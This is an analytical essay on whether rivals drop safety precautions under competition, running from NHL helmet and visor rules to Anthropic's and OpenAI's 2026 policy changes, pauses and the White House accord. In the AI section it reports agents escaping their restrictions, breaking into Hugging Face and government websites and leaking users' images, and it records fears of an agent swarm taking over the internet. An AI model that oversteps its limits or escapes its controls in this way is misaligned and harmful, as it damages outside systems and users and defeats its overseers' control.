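All three NHL rules exempted players who were already in the league, so none of them applied to everyone. That is odd if the players were in the trap that the helmet story describes. The player Newsweek quoted had imagined a rule for everyone. A bareheaded veteran in 1979 who wanted to escape the trap would have asked for a rule that covered both him and his opponents. The actual rule let him stay bareheaded and forced only newcomers to give up the supposed edge. The union agreed to the same kind of exemption for neck guards.

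These exemptions are weak evidence against the third condition, that each party would rather everyone kept the precaution than everyone dropped it. A union may exempt a minority who hate the equipment because that is easier than fighting them, even if the majority would welcome a rule. Players can also lose interest in a common rule once most others have adopted the precaution, as the last third did in the parallel-lines league. About a third of NHL players were bareheaded in 1978–79, and they might have welcomed a rule ten years earlier.

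Other organizers require every player to wear a neck guard. The Olympics did, and the women's professional league will in 2026–27, according to FOX 9's *PWHL requiring neck guards in 2026-2027 season, high-sticking puck allowed*. Tom Wilson of Canada found his guard a little warm at the Olympics but added that "everyone's in the same boat", and heat that bothers all players equally does not change who wins.

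### How large is the edge?

The first condition, that a person who drops the precaution alone gains an edge, is the easiest to test in principle, because hockey has detailed records of individual performance. Players have long said that headgear impairs sight, hearing and cooling. But the evidence on helmets is mostly stories like Lafleur's. He took his helmet off in his fourth season, scored at least 50 goals in each of six straight seasons, and later said he started playing well when he decided not to wear it. But he was 23 that year, an age at which many players improve anyway.

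A laboratory-style test supports the complaint about sight, at least for the full-face masks that children wear. *Facemasks Block Lower Visual Field in Youth Ice Hockey* found that a mask blocks much of the downward view. In a normal hockey stance, most players could see the blade of their own stick without moving their heads only if they wore no mask. With a mask, they would have to look down and take their eyes off the other players. The test took place off the ice, and NHL visors, unlike these masks, leave the lower face open.

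Chong and Restrepo compared the same players' scoring in the NHL, where visors were optional, and in leagues that required them. Players who had to put on a visor scored fewer goals per game, but the effect was small and not very robust, and they suspect that some of the players' complaints about visors are exaggerated. Even an exaggerated belief that visors hurt performance can keep players from wearing them. But if the true effect is that small, telling players so might increase visor use as much as a rule would.

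These figures are for visors, so they are not direct evidence about the heavier and hotter helmets of 1969. A player could also score fewer goals for reasons other than blurred vision, such as taking more penalties and so spending less time on the ice.

Scoring records are less useful for testing the second condition, that the edge vanishes when everyone drops the precaution. The edge in winning must vanish, because every game has the same number of winners whatever the players wear. But if everyone took off his helmet, all the players would still be more comfortable and see better, and the game might be faster or more skillful. This is the benefit *b* from the two-rival contest, and it can't be measured by comparing one player with another. One would have to compare whole seasons, but helmets' effect would be hard to isolate because the NHL also added teams and many more European players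 between the 1960s and the 1990s, while equipment improved.

### Protected players take more risks

Chong and Restrepo were mainly interested in a different effect, risk compensation, in which a person who feels protected may behave more recklessly. Economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who described it for car safety in 1975. If the effect is strong enough, a safety rule can fail to reduce injuries, or can move them from the people who wear the equipment to those around them.

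The study measured recklessness by penalty minutes, the time a player spends off the ice for offenses such as tripping, slashing and charging. Of the 833 players, 268 always wore a visor in the NHL in those years and 565 never did. Outside the NHL, in European, minor and junior leagues, all of them had to wear visors. Only the 565 changed equipment between leagues, so the penalties of the other 268 show how much penalties differ between leagues for other reasons.

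| Penalty minutes per game | NHL | Leagues that require visors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wear a visor | 0.64 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Wear one only if forced | 0.93 | 1.60 | 0.67 |

Both groups took more penalties outside the NHL, but the increase was 0.15 minutes per game larger for players who had to put on a visor. After allowing for differences between individual players, leagues and seasons, Chong and Restrepo put the effect at 0.188 minutes per game (standard error 0.048), about a sixth of the average of 1.13. Over an 82-game season, that is about 15 minutes, or seven or eight two-minute penalties.

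A labor dispute that cancelled the NHL's 2004–05 season allowed a second test. Many players spent the year in Europe or the minor leagues, where some had to wear visors. Among 236 such players, being forced to wear a visor raised penalties by 0.438 minutes per game (standard error 0.133). Those who had to wear visors and those who did not had behaved similarly in the NHL beforehand, and the gap closed when they returned and the visors came off.

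Rougher players might react differently to a new league for reasons unrelated to visors. Chong and Restrepo checked this by looking at moves between two leagues that both required visors, and found no significant difference between the groups. When they estimated the effect separately for 24 leagues, it was positive in all but two small ones. Allowing players of different ages, sizes, positions and nationalities to react differently to visor leagues lowered the main estimate only to 0.146. The result is fairly convincing for players whom a league forces to wear a visor, but we can't infer from it how anyone who chooses to wear one behaves.

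More penalties need not mean more injuries, and visors seem to protect their wearers. Optiknow's *Eye injuries are costly to hockey teams* (2013) reports on a study of 149 eye injuries in the NHL, which found that players without a visor were 4.23 times as likely to suffer one. It also found that the most aggressive players were the most averse to visors, so their style of play may explain some of the difference. *The Effect of Visors on Head and Facial Injury* (2006) found that in the 2001–02 season, players with visors had fewer eye injuries and fewer other non-concussion head injuries than players without them. Concussions were about equally common in both groups.

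None of these injury studies would detect harm that visor wearers do to others. If a player with a visor swings his stick more freely, the person he hits may or may not be wearing one, so comparing injuries between the two groups would miss the effect. Long-run injury counts don't help either. *Concussion in the National Hockey League*, a review of medical studies, finds that the recorded concussion rate rose more than tenfold between 1986–87 and 2011–12, but nearly everyone wore a helmet throughout that period, so the rise should not be blamed on helmets. The review suggests that bigger and stronger players may be part of the reason. Doctors may also have become more willing to diagnose concussions.

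### When opponents respond to the equipment

Some of Barry's holdouts thought protection changed how other players treated them. After a concussion in 1987, Marsh wore a helmet for the rest of the season and said he had never taken so many dirty shots, elbows and high sticks. He took it off because "the game was a lot safer" without it. Smyth thought opponents might have kept their sticks lower during the ten games he played without a helmet. Snepsts believed players across the league raised their sticks when visors arrived.

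If these players were right, opponents held back to avoid fracturing a bareheaded man's skull, and they would also do so in a league where everyone was bareheaded. Going without a helmet would then have a benefit that the usual story leaves out and that remains when everyone does it. The case for a helmet rule would be weaker than it looks, because rougher play would offset part of the protection. However, these are the memories of men who had chosen to play without helmets, and Green's fractured skull shows that a bare head did not deter every blow with a stick. Chong and Restrepo's finding that players adjust to equipment makes the account more plausible, but they studied how players respond to their own visors rather than to what their opponents wear.

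Risk compensation is more troubling among rivals than for a person acting alone. The earlier two-rival contest, with a benefit from speed of 2 and an edge of 10, shows why when the precaution is careful driving. If reckless driving carries an expected harm of 13, both rivals drive carefully and each gets 50. If an organizer then gives both a device that lowers the harm to 6, each does better by driving recklessly. Both do so, neither gains on the other, and each gets 46. The device leaves them worse off because it lowers the harm enough to make both reckless, but the remaining harm still exceeds the benefit from speed. If it had lowered the harm to 1, both would still have driven recklessly but would have gotten 51. The example ignores the lives that such a device saves in accidents not caused by recklessness.

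### Stock cars

Motor racing is a natural place to look for this, since drivers compete directly on speed and organizers keep adding safety equipment. Chong and Restrepo discuss two earlier studies of NASCAR, the leading American stock-car series. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) both found that drivers took more risks when their cars became safer.

Racing has an advantage over hockey as evidence because every driver must comply with a safety rule, so researchers don't have to determine who used the equipment. But this also leaves no exempt drivers for comparison. Chong and Restrepo object that the studies cannot separate the effect of a rule from other trends in racing accidents, and that they use imperfect measures of drivers' risk-taking. For example, accidents might have risen even without a rule if cars became faster or fields more evenly matched in the years after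 it was introduced. The racing results agree with those of the visor study, but the visor study is better evidence.

Neither kind of result shows that competition causes the recklessness. A driver alone on a track might also go faster in a safer car. Race records could provide a more direct test by showing whether drivers crash more when a rival is close to them in the championship standings, where a little extra speed is most likely to change someone's rank. The test would have to compare drivers in equally heavy traffic but with different gaps in the standings, because evenly matched drivers also tend to run close together on the track, and cars that run close together collide more often even if everyone is careful.

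## What AI developers have done under competition

Hockey has decades of scoring records, and each of the NHL's equipment rules left some players exempt, so researchers can compare players with and without a precaution. There is no comparable data on AI developers, because there are few of them, each makes only a handful of major safety decisions a year, and outsiders learn of most of these from the companies themselves. Researchers can at best treat each decision like a medical case report and ask of each whether the company dropped or kept a precaution, whether it cited its rivals, whether it gained or lost ground, and whether its rivals responded.

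### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. For example, it required stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe this promise as a commitment to pause development.

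Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that general promise. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

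Anthropic cited its rivals when it changed its policy, but it was responding to what it expected them to do rather than to anything they had done. It wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In an assurance game, expectations about what others will do are enough to produce the worse equilibrium.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition in its announcement. It said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the results did not prove the risk was high either. It also complained that the federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and it doubted that any company could build the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report calls the highest level of protection for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "currently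 not possible". A company without rivals could not build such safeguards either, but it could more easily wait until they became possible.

Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe is harder to accept. In Gan's model, the risk falls when one of three labs holds back, though by much less than when all three do. Anthropic is right only if the safety research and influence that a careful developer loses by pausing would have reduced the risk more than the pause does. That is possible, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument to justify keeping up with them.

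In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and will delay until it does.
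- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can delay while ahead, and a player in an assurance game matches careful competitors. But Anthropic did not promise to delay when several companies are close together and it cannot tell how careful the others are. That may well be the usual case, since Anthropic admitted that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies.

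Anthropic gave up a promise here rather than a safeguard it was using. It said it would keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before. In an update that April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

Anthropic did not obviously speed up after loosening its written policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise skeptical of the company. A developer that loosens its written policy may therefore still be cautious in practice, at least while it is ahead.

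Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded to its original 2023 policy by adopting broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This suggests that a precaution can spread without a common rule, but a developer gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing. The response to the 2026 version came mainly from observers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. If rivals share that distrust, Anthropic's new promises to match their restraint will do little to encourage them to hold back.

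### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already allowed for looser requirements in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

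If dropping safeguards were a company's dominant choice, it would drop them whatever its rivals did and would not need such a clause. The clause fits an assurance game better, or a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which companies respond to each other's moves. It might also deter a rival from releasing an unsafe system, since the rival could not count on being the only one with weak safeguards. But companies also write these documents for the public, and one in a prisoner's dilemma might include the same clause as an excuse for dropping safeguards later.

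The effect of OpenAI's clause also depends on what its safeguards would have to be more protective than. If they only had to be slightly better than the careless rival's, every developer with such a clause could gradually lower its standards to just above the weakest, and the least careful company would set the pace, as Anthropic feared.

A company can also relax precautions without a clause that permits it. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4.

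### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI tightened its precautions in 2026. In July, many AI agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, meaning the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

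OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August, citing the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This is one of the few public figures for the burden a precaution places on an AI developer. A rival without the monitoring could use that computing power to train models or serve customers.

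In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They gave it as an example of how hard such decisions are when a company does not know whether other labs apply comparable standards.

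The September pause also followed OpenAI's own failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that an agent in training had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also gained unauthorized access to government websites. In early December, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

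OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that it delays models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and trains frontier models without live internet access. It acknowledged that its requirements slow its releases.

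### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the protection of the model's weights and its alignment, or how closely it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

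*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is about half the gap between a leader and its nearest rival.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, in addition to the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making the next generation more capable until at least 14 days after training it. The company calls this a trial and exempts security and safety research.

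Amodei wants the law to require every company at or near the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted alone. A company would behave this way if it lost ground by waiting alone but not when everyone waited. Anthropic may also have chosen the shorter wait because it wanted to try one before adopting a longer one.

Tech Trenches doubts how much Anthropic gave up. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when the work is good enough to continue. It released new models on 22 September and again on 9 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the delay.

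The best evidence that the delay was real is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October before its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches considers this credible because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This warning supports the first condition of a helmet problem, that a company loses relative position by keeping a precaution while others drop it, but only weakly, because prospectuses list even unlikely risks.

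Anthropic's share price rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but the rise is not a measure of what the delay cost, because investors had been able to read about the delay for a month and some index funds had to buy the stock that day.

OpenAI published proposals for shared safety standards a few hours after Amodei's essay. It cited its September pause as an example of its own restraint and published its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies need a measure like this to see whether the others are keeping to a pace. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, and outsiders cannot check the company's figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

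Google seems to have kept up its pace of model releases. Freedom Bunker's repost *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google would have planned these releases before it heard of Anthropic's delay, so they are not a response to it.

### Why a company might hold back alone

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Precaution | How the company mentioned rivals | Effect on its position | Response from rivals |
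|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause, April 2025 | May relax it under conditions | A rival might release an unsafe system | None from the clause alone | None clearly linked to it |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Dropped a promise, kept existing safeguards | Rivals might not pause | No visible gain | None clearly linked to it |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Tightened | Pausing cost it ground | A loss of unknown size | None clearly linked to them |
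| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Tightened | Six weeks matter in a close race | A loss of up to six weeks or more | OpenAI proposed shared standards |

In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, nobody keeps the precaution alone, so that model doesn't explain OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's delay. The simplest explanation is that the expected harm had become large enough to deter them without a rule, as it can in the earlier two-rival contest. A company can learn from an incident like the Hugging Face break-in that it had underestimated the harm to itself. It may then slow down even though its rivals do not, while still cutting precautions against risks that seem smaller.

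Some of that harm comes from legal action. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. A White House task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to them. A company whose agents break into other people's systems therefore has a reason to control them better before it trains stronger ones.

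Customers and investors may also punish a company for visible failures, so safety can help it compete, as in Tsoy's model of chatbots. Few businesses would want an agent that escapes its restrictions. Anthropic had no incident to explain, but it had good reason to look responsible when it announced its delay, 11 days after its shares began trading.

Better security also protects the company itself. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to protect its model's weights, which a thief could use to run an expensive model without paying to develop it. That reason for delay would apply even to a company that cared only about staying ahead.

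OpenAI's August slowdown also followed a rule the company had set for itself before knowing which model would trigger it. Breaking the rule publicly would have damaged OpenAI's reputation, and the company could not easily have used its clause about careless rivals, because the danger came from its own model.

Companies may also have held back in the hope that rivals would do the same. Altman and Brockman's account is evidence against this explanation of the September pause, because a company cannot reward rivals for holding back if it cannot see whether they are. These explanations are compatible, and concern for the public may also have contributed.

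### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts summarizes as follows:

1. Internal controls during training and deployment track a model's behavior in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
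2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and enforces any repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". It is like a hockey league in which each team inspects its own helmets, hires someone to check the inspections, and reports to its own directors. A board that finds a problem must decide whether to fix it even if that means falling behind, the same decision the company would face without the accord.

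The accord could still help if the companies are in an assurance game. Anthropic promised to match its competitors' safety if it had strong evidence of their safety, and outside audits could provide that evidence. But the auditors report to each company's board, so rivals would learn the results only if that company shared them. The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign, including all those in China.

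The signatories met administration officials in early December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. By then each company will also "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make it easier to notice if a company falls behind on its promises. However, each company sets its own standards, so one could make them lower than its rivals' and still meet the deadline.

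The White House has also considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force would matter most in a prisoner's dilemma, where promises alone do not change anyone's best choice.

### Laws that reach some rivals

Several governments have gone further than a voluntary accord and have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's announcement of its new policy cites such requirements in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules.

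Each of these governments can bind only the developers within its reach. This limit matters less for competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both prepare documents to comply with such laws, than for their competition with a foreign company that does no business in those places. As Frank and Sunstein argued about safety rules for workers, a rule has to cover the people who compete with one another. Anthropic recommends in its policy that outside bodies oversee all relevant frontier developers, and that countries align their rules "to avoid a race to the bottom".

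A duty to publish a framework also does not determine how much protection it must provide. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so it can rewrite its voluntary promises without changing its legal obligations. These laws make precautions easier to see, since a company that has to publish its safety rules cannot weaken them on paper without its rivals noticing, though it could still apply them less carefully.

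### Is there a race with China?

American politicians often say that strict rules would help China win the race to build advanced AI. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is no such race because there is no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but countries can keep improving their AI indefinitely. To win for good, one country would have to conquer the other, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation.

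Arbel and Tokson also argue that a lead is hard to keep because knowledge spreads, so a country that speeds up its own AI development also speeds up its rival's. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024. But the model's success showed other companies that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

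Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last. Makers of advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have stayed ahead for decades, but their advantage rests on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. An AI system that could improve itself might also give its owner a growing lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would limit progress. Much of the disagreement about the value of racing is over whether a lead would grow, since a few weeks' lead could matter a great deal if it compounds but matters little if rivals soon catch up.

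If they are right, the prize for being first is smaller than many politicians think. In the two-rival contest, a smaller prize means a smaller edge, so a company or country is more likely to keep the precaution. A developer that holds back also loses less, because it can later learn from those who went ahead.

But a race can push rivals to give up safety precautions even if it has no finish line. In Han and colleagues' model of a long race, unsafe teams take revenue from safe ones even though the prize hardly matters. Hockey teams also compete for a new prize each season. An AI company with a three-month lead can win customers while it is ahead, even if it later loses that lead.

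Arbel and Tokson also worry that talk of a race can create one. If each country invests more because it believes the other is racing, each sees the other's investment as proof of a race. This is close to an assurance game in which both sides are stuck in the worse equilibrium, so it is more a reason to think the race is avoidable than to think it does not exist.

Their argument is about the United States and China, but the companies in these cases also face American rivals only a few months behind. Arbel and Tokson accept that ordinary competition between companies would continue without the idea of a national race, but they expect developers would then spend more time testing their systems, if only to avoid liability. They also suggest that the race gives companies a convenient excuse for neglecting safety.

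### Why no case isolates the effect of competition

Measuring what competition does to safety requires knowing what the same company would have done without rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic had close rivals throughout the period, so neither has a year without competition to use as a comparison. Several other things also changed within a few months in 2026: models became more capable, agents broke into outside systems, regulators opened an investigation, and Anthropic sold shares to the public. More capable models increase both the danger and the potential reward, so a company could have stronger reasons both to slow down and to speed up.

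The companies' own explanations are only weak evidence of why they acted. Anthropic blamed its rivals when it loosened a rule in February, and it stressed what it was giving up when it paused in November. Both explanations may be true, but they also made the company look better, so it had reason to give them either way.

The known cases are a biased sample. Companies announce new policies and pauses, but they have no reason to announce that a team cut a test from three weeks to three days. If competition mostly wears away precautions in small steps, the public record will make developers look more careful than they are.

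It is also hard to tell whether weaker precautions gave a company an advantage. A company's position also depends on its researchers, computing power, money and luck, and outsiders don't know when a delayed model would otherwise have been released. Even Amodei, who had access to Anthropic's plans, could only estimate how much the company had lost by holding back Mythos.

A better test would use events, such as a competitor's surprise release, that change how close the rivals are without changing how dangerous a company's own models are. If developers then spent less time testing their next models than they had planned, competition would be the likely cause. The test would require records of planned and actual testing times for many models. The outside auditors that the accord's signatories agreed to hire could collect these records, but the companies would have to let them publish the results.

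## Ballots, open letters and public statements

Rivals who drop a precaution to get ahead may all end up better off or all worse off, so an observer cannot tell from the race alone whether they are in a helmet trap. The two cases differ on the third condition, that each party would rather everyone kept the precaution than everyone dropped it. Evidence on this preference comes mostly from what people say they want and how they vote.

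In his Taipei Times column, Frank similarly suggested that the rules people support may reveal more about their values than the choices they make individually. His main example was a vote by hockey players.

### The secret ballot

Frank wrote in a column that players voting in secret "almost always favor a rule requiring the gear". He did not say when they voted, who organized the ballots or how many players took part. The column first appeared in the New York Times, according to the website of Miller Samuel, a property appraisal firm.

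Two years later, *The New Yorker* (2007) used the story to explain why voters support higher fuel-economy standards. In its version, most players went without helmets, but "most players also said" in secret ballots that the league should require them. The behavioral economist Dan Ariely repeated the passage word for word in *N.H.L and fuel-economy*. Frank's wording suggests a series of votes that nearly all went the same way, while the magazine's suggests that a majority of players favored a rule. None of the three accounts identifies a specific ballot.

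Schelling's 1973 paper does not document a ballot. It quotes Newsweek's unnamed player, who predicted that nobody would mind a helmet rule, but he was guessing about his colleagues. The ballot story remains an anecdote because no one has produced a date or a vote count. It may have grown out of the player's remark, or players may have held a vote whose result was never made public.

The result of a vote on a helmet rule would depend heavily on when it was held. Wise and Scott, who modeled how helmets spread through the league, put helmet use at almost zero in the mid-1960s, and by 1978–79 about 70 percent of players wore one. In the 21-player league with parallel payoff lines, every player should vote for a rule if nobody yet wears a helmet. Once 15 do, the other six would vote against it, even though they still prefer a league where everyone wears a helmet to one where nobody does. A divided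 vote would therefore not refute the third condition, because voters compare the rule with the league as it is, not with a league in which everybody has dropped the precaution.

The players' union agreed to equipment rules, but its consent is weaker evidence of players' views than a ballot would be, because the rules exempted players already in the league. The 1979 rule even gave veterans who played without helmets a slight advantage, since their new opponents had to wear them.

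A secret ballot matters because players feared ridicule, according to Newsweek. A player who favored helmets might have kept quiet in the dressing room but voted for a rule in private, so public statements would have understated support for it. AI executives in 2026 had more reason to fear looking reckless than looking timid, so their public statements may overstate how much restraint they want.

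### A letter from employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about automated AI research. They warned that AI systems that speed up the development of their successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning to control how fast the most advanced AI develops.

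An early copy had 1,171 names. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher count the next day. By 13 September the number had reached 1,386, according to the reference list of Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. People at several rival companies, including some that were behind in the race, therefore supported the request.

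The AI Daily Brief pointed out that the signatories signed as individuals. OpenAI and Anthropic also commented as companies. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic cited its research on self-improving AI as a reason to build the tools.

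The letter bears directly on the first condition. Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they were in a position to know this about the companies. It bears less directly on the third condition, because the signatories asked only for the option of slowing down and, as Mowshowitz noted, did not call for a change of pace now. An employee who thought the current speed was right could still sign.

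Some individuals went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter that going slower would give people time to make AI go well, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, said he would press a button that day to slow AI down globally. Both statements clearly meet the third condition, but they come from two people who chose to speak, so their views may not be typical.

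John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he had signed partly because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge would be useful in an assurance game, where each party holds back once it knows that the others want to. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

The 1,386 signatures show that support for building the tools was not confined to one company or to junior staff. They do not show what the typical employee thinks. Google and Meta alone employ many times that number of people, although most of them do not work on frontier models, and the letter does not record how many people read it and chose not to sign.

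### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) went beyond the letter and called for slower progress now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

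He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

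Amodei expected such a strategy to give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is the reasoning of the hockey player who would wear a helmet if his opponents had to.

He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown earlier. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought the extra time would be of little use because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his account, the third condition did not hold for him in 2023 but did in 2026. A party's preference for general restraint can change as a technology develops, so a statement from one year is poor evidence of what that party prefers in another.

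### Wanting a rule and slowing down alone

Several of Amodei's rivals replied within days. The table is based on The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* and separates what each executive said about restraint in general from what he promised for his own company.

| Executive | On general restraint | Promise for his own company |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Shared standards and limits on the pace | Embedded evaluators |
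| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | None |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Backs independent auditors and ways to make pacing "more than just talk" | A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models |

In these replies, none of the five promised to slow down alone. Amodei and Altman promised to let outsiders watch them, which makes mutual restraint easier to verify but does not restrain anyone. Hassabis pointed to his company's earlier proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan, as Outlook India noted in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

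Altman had been moving towards this position since the summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

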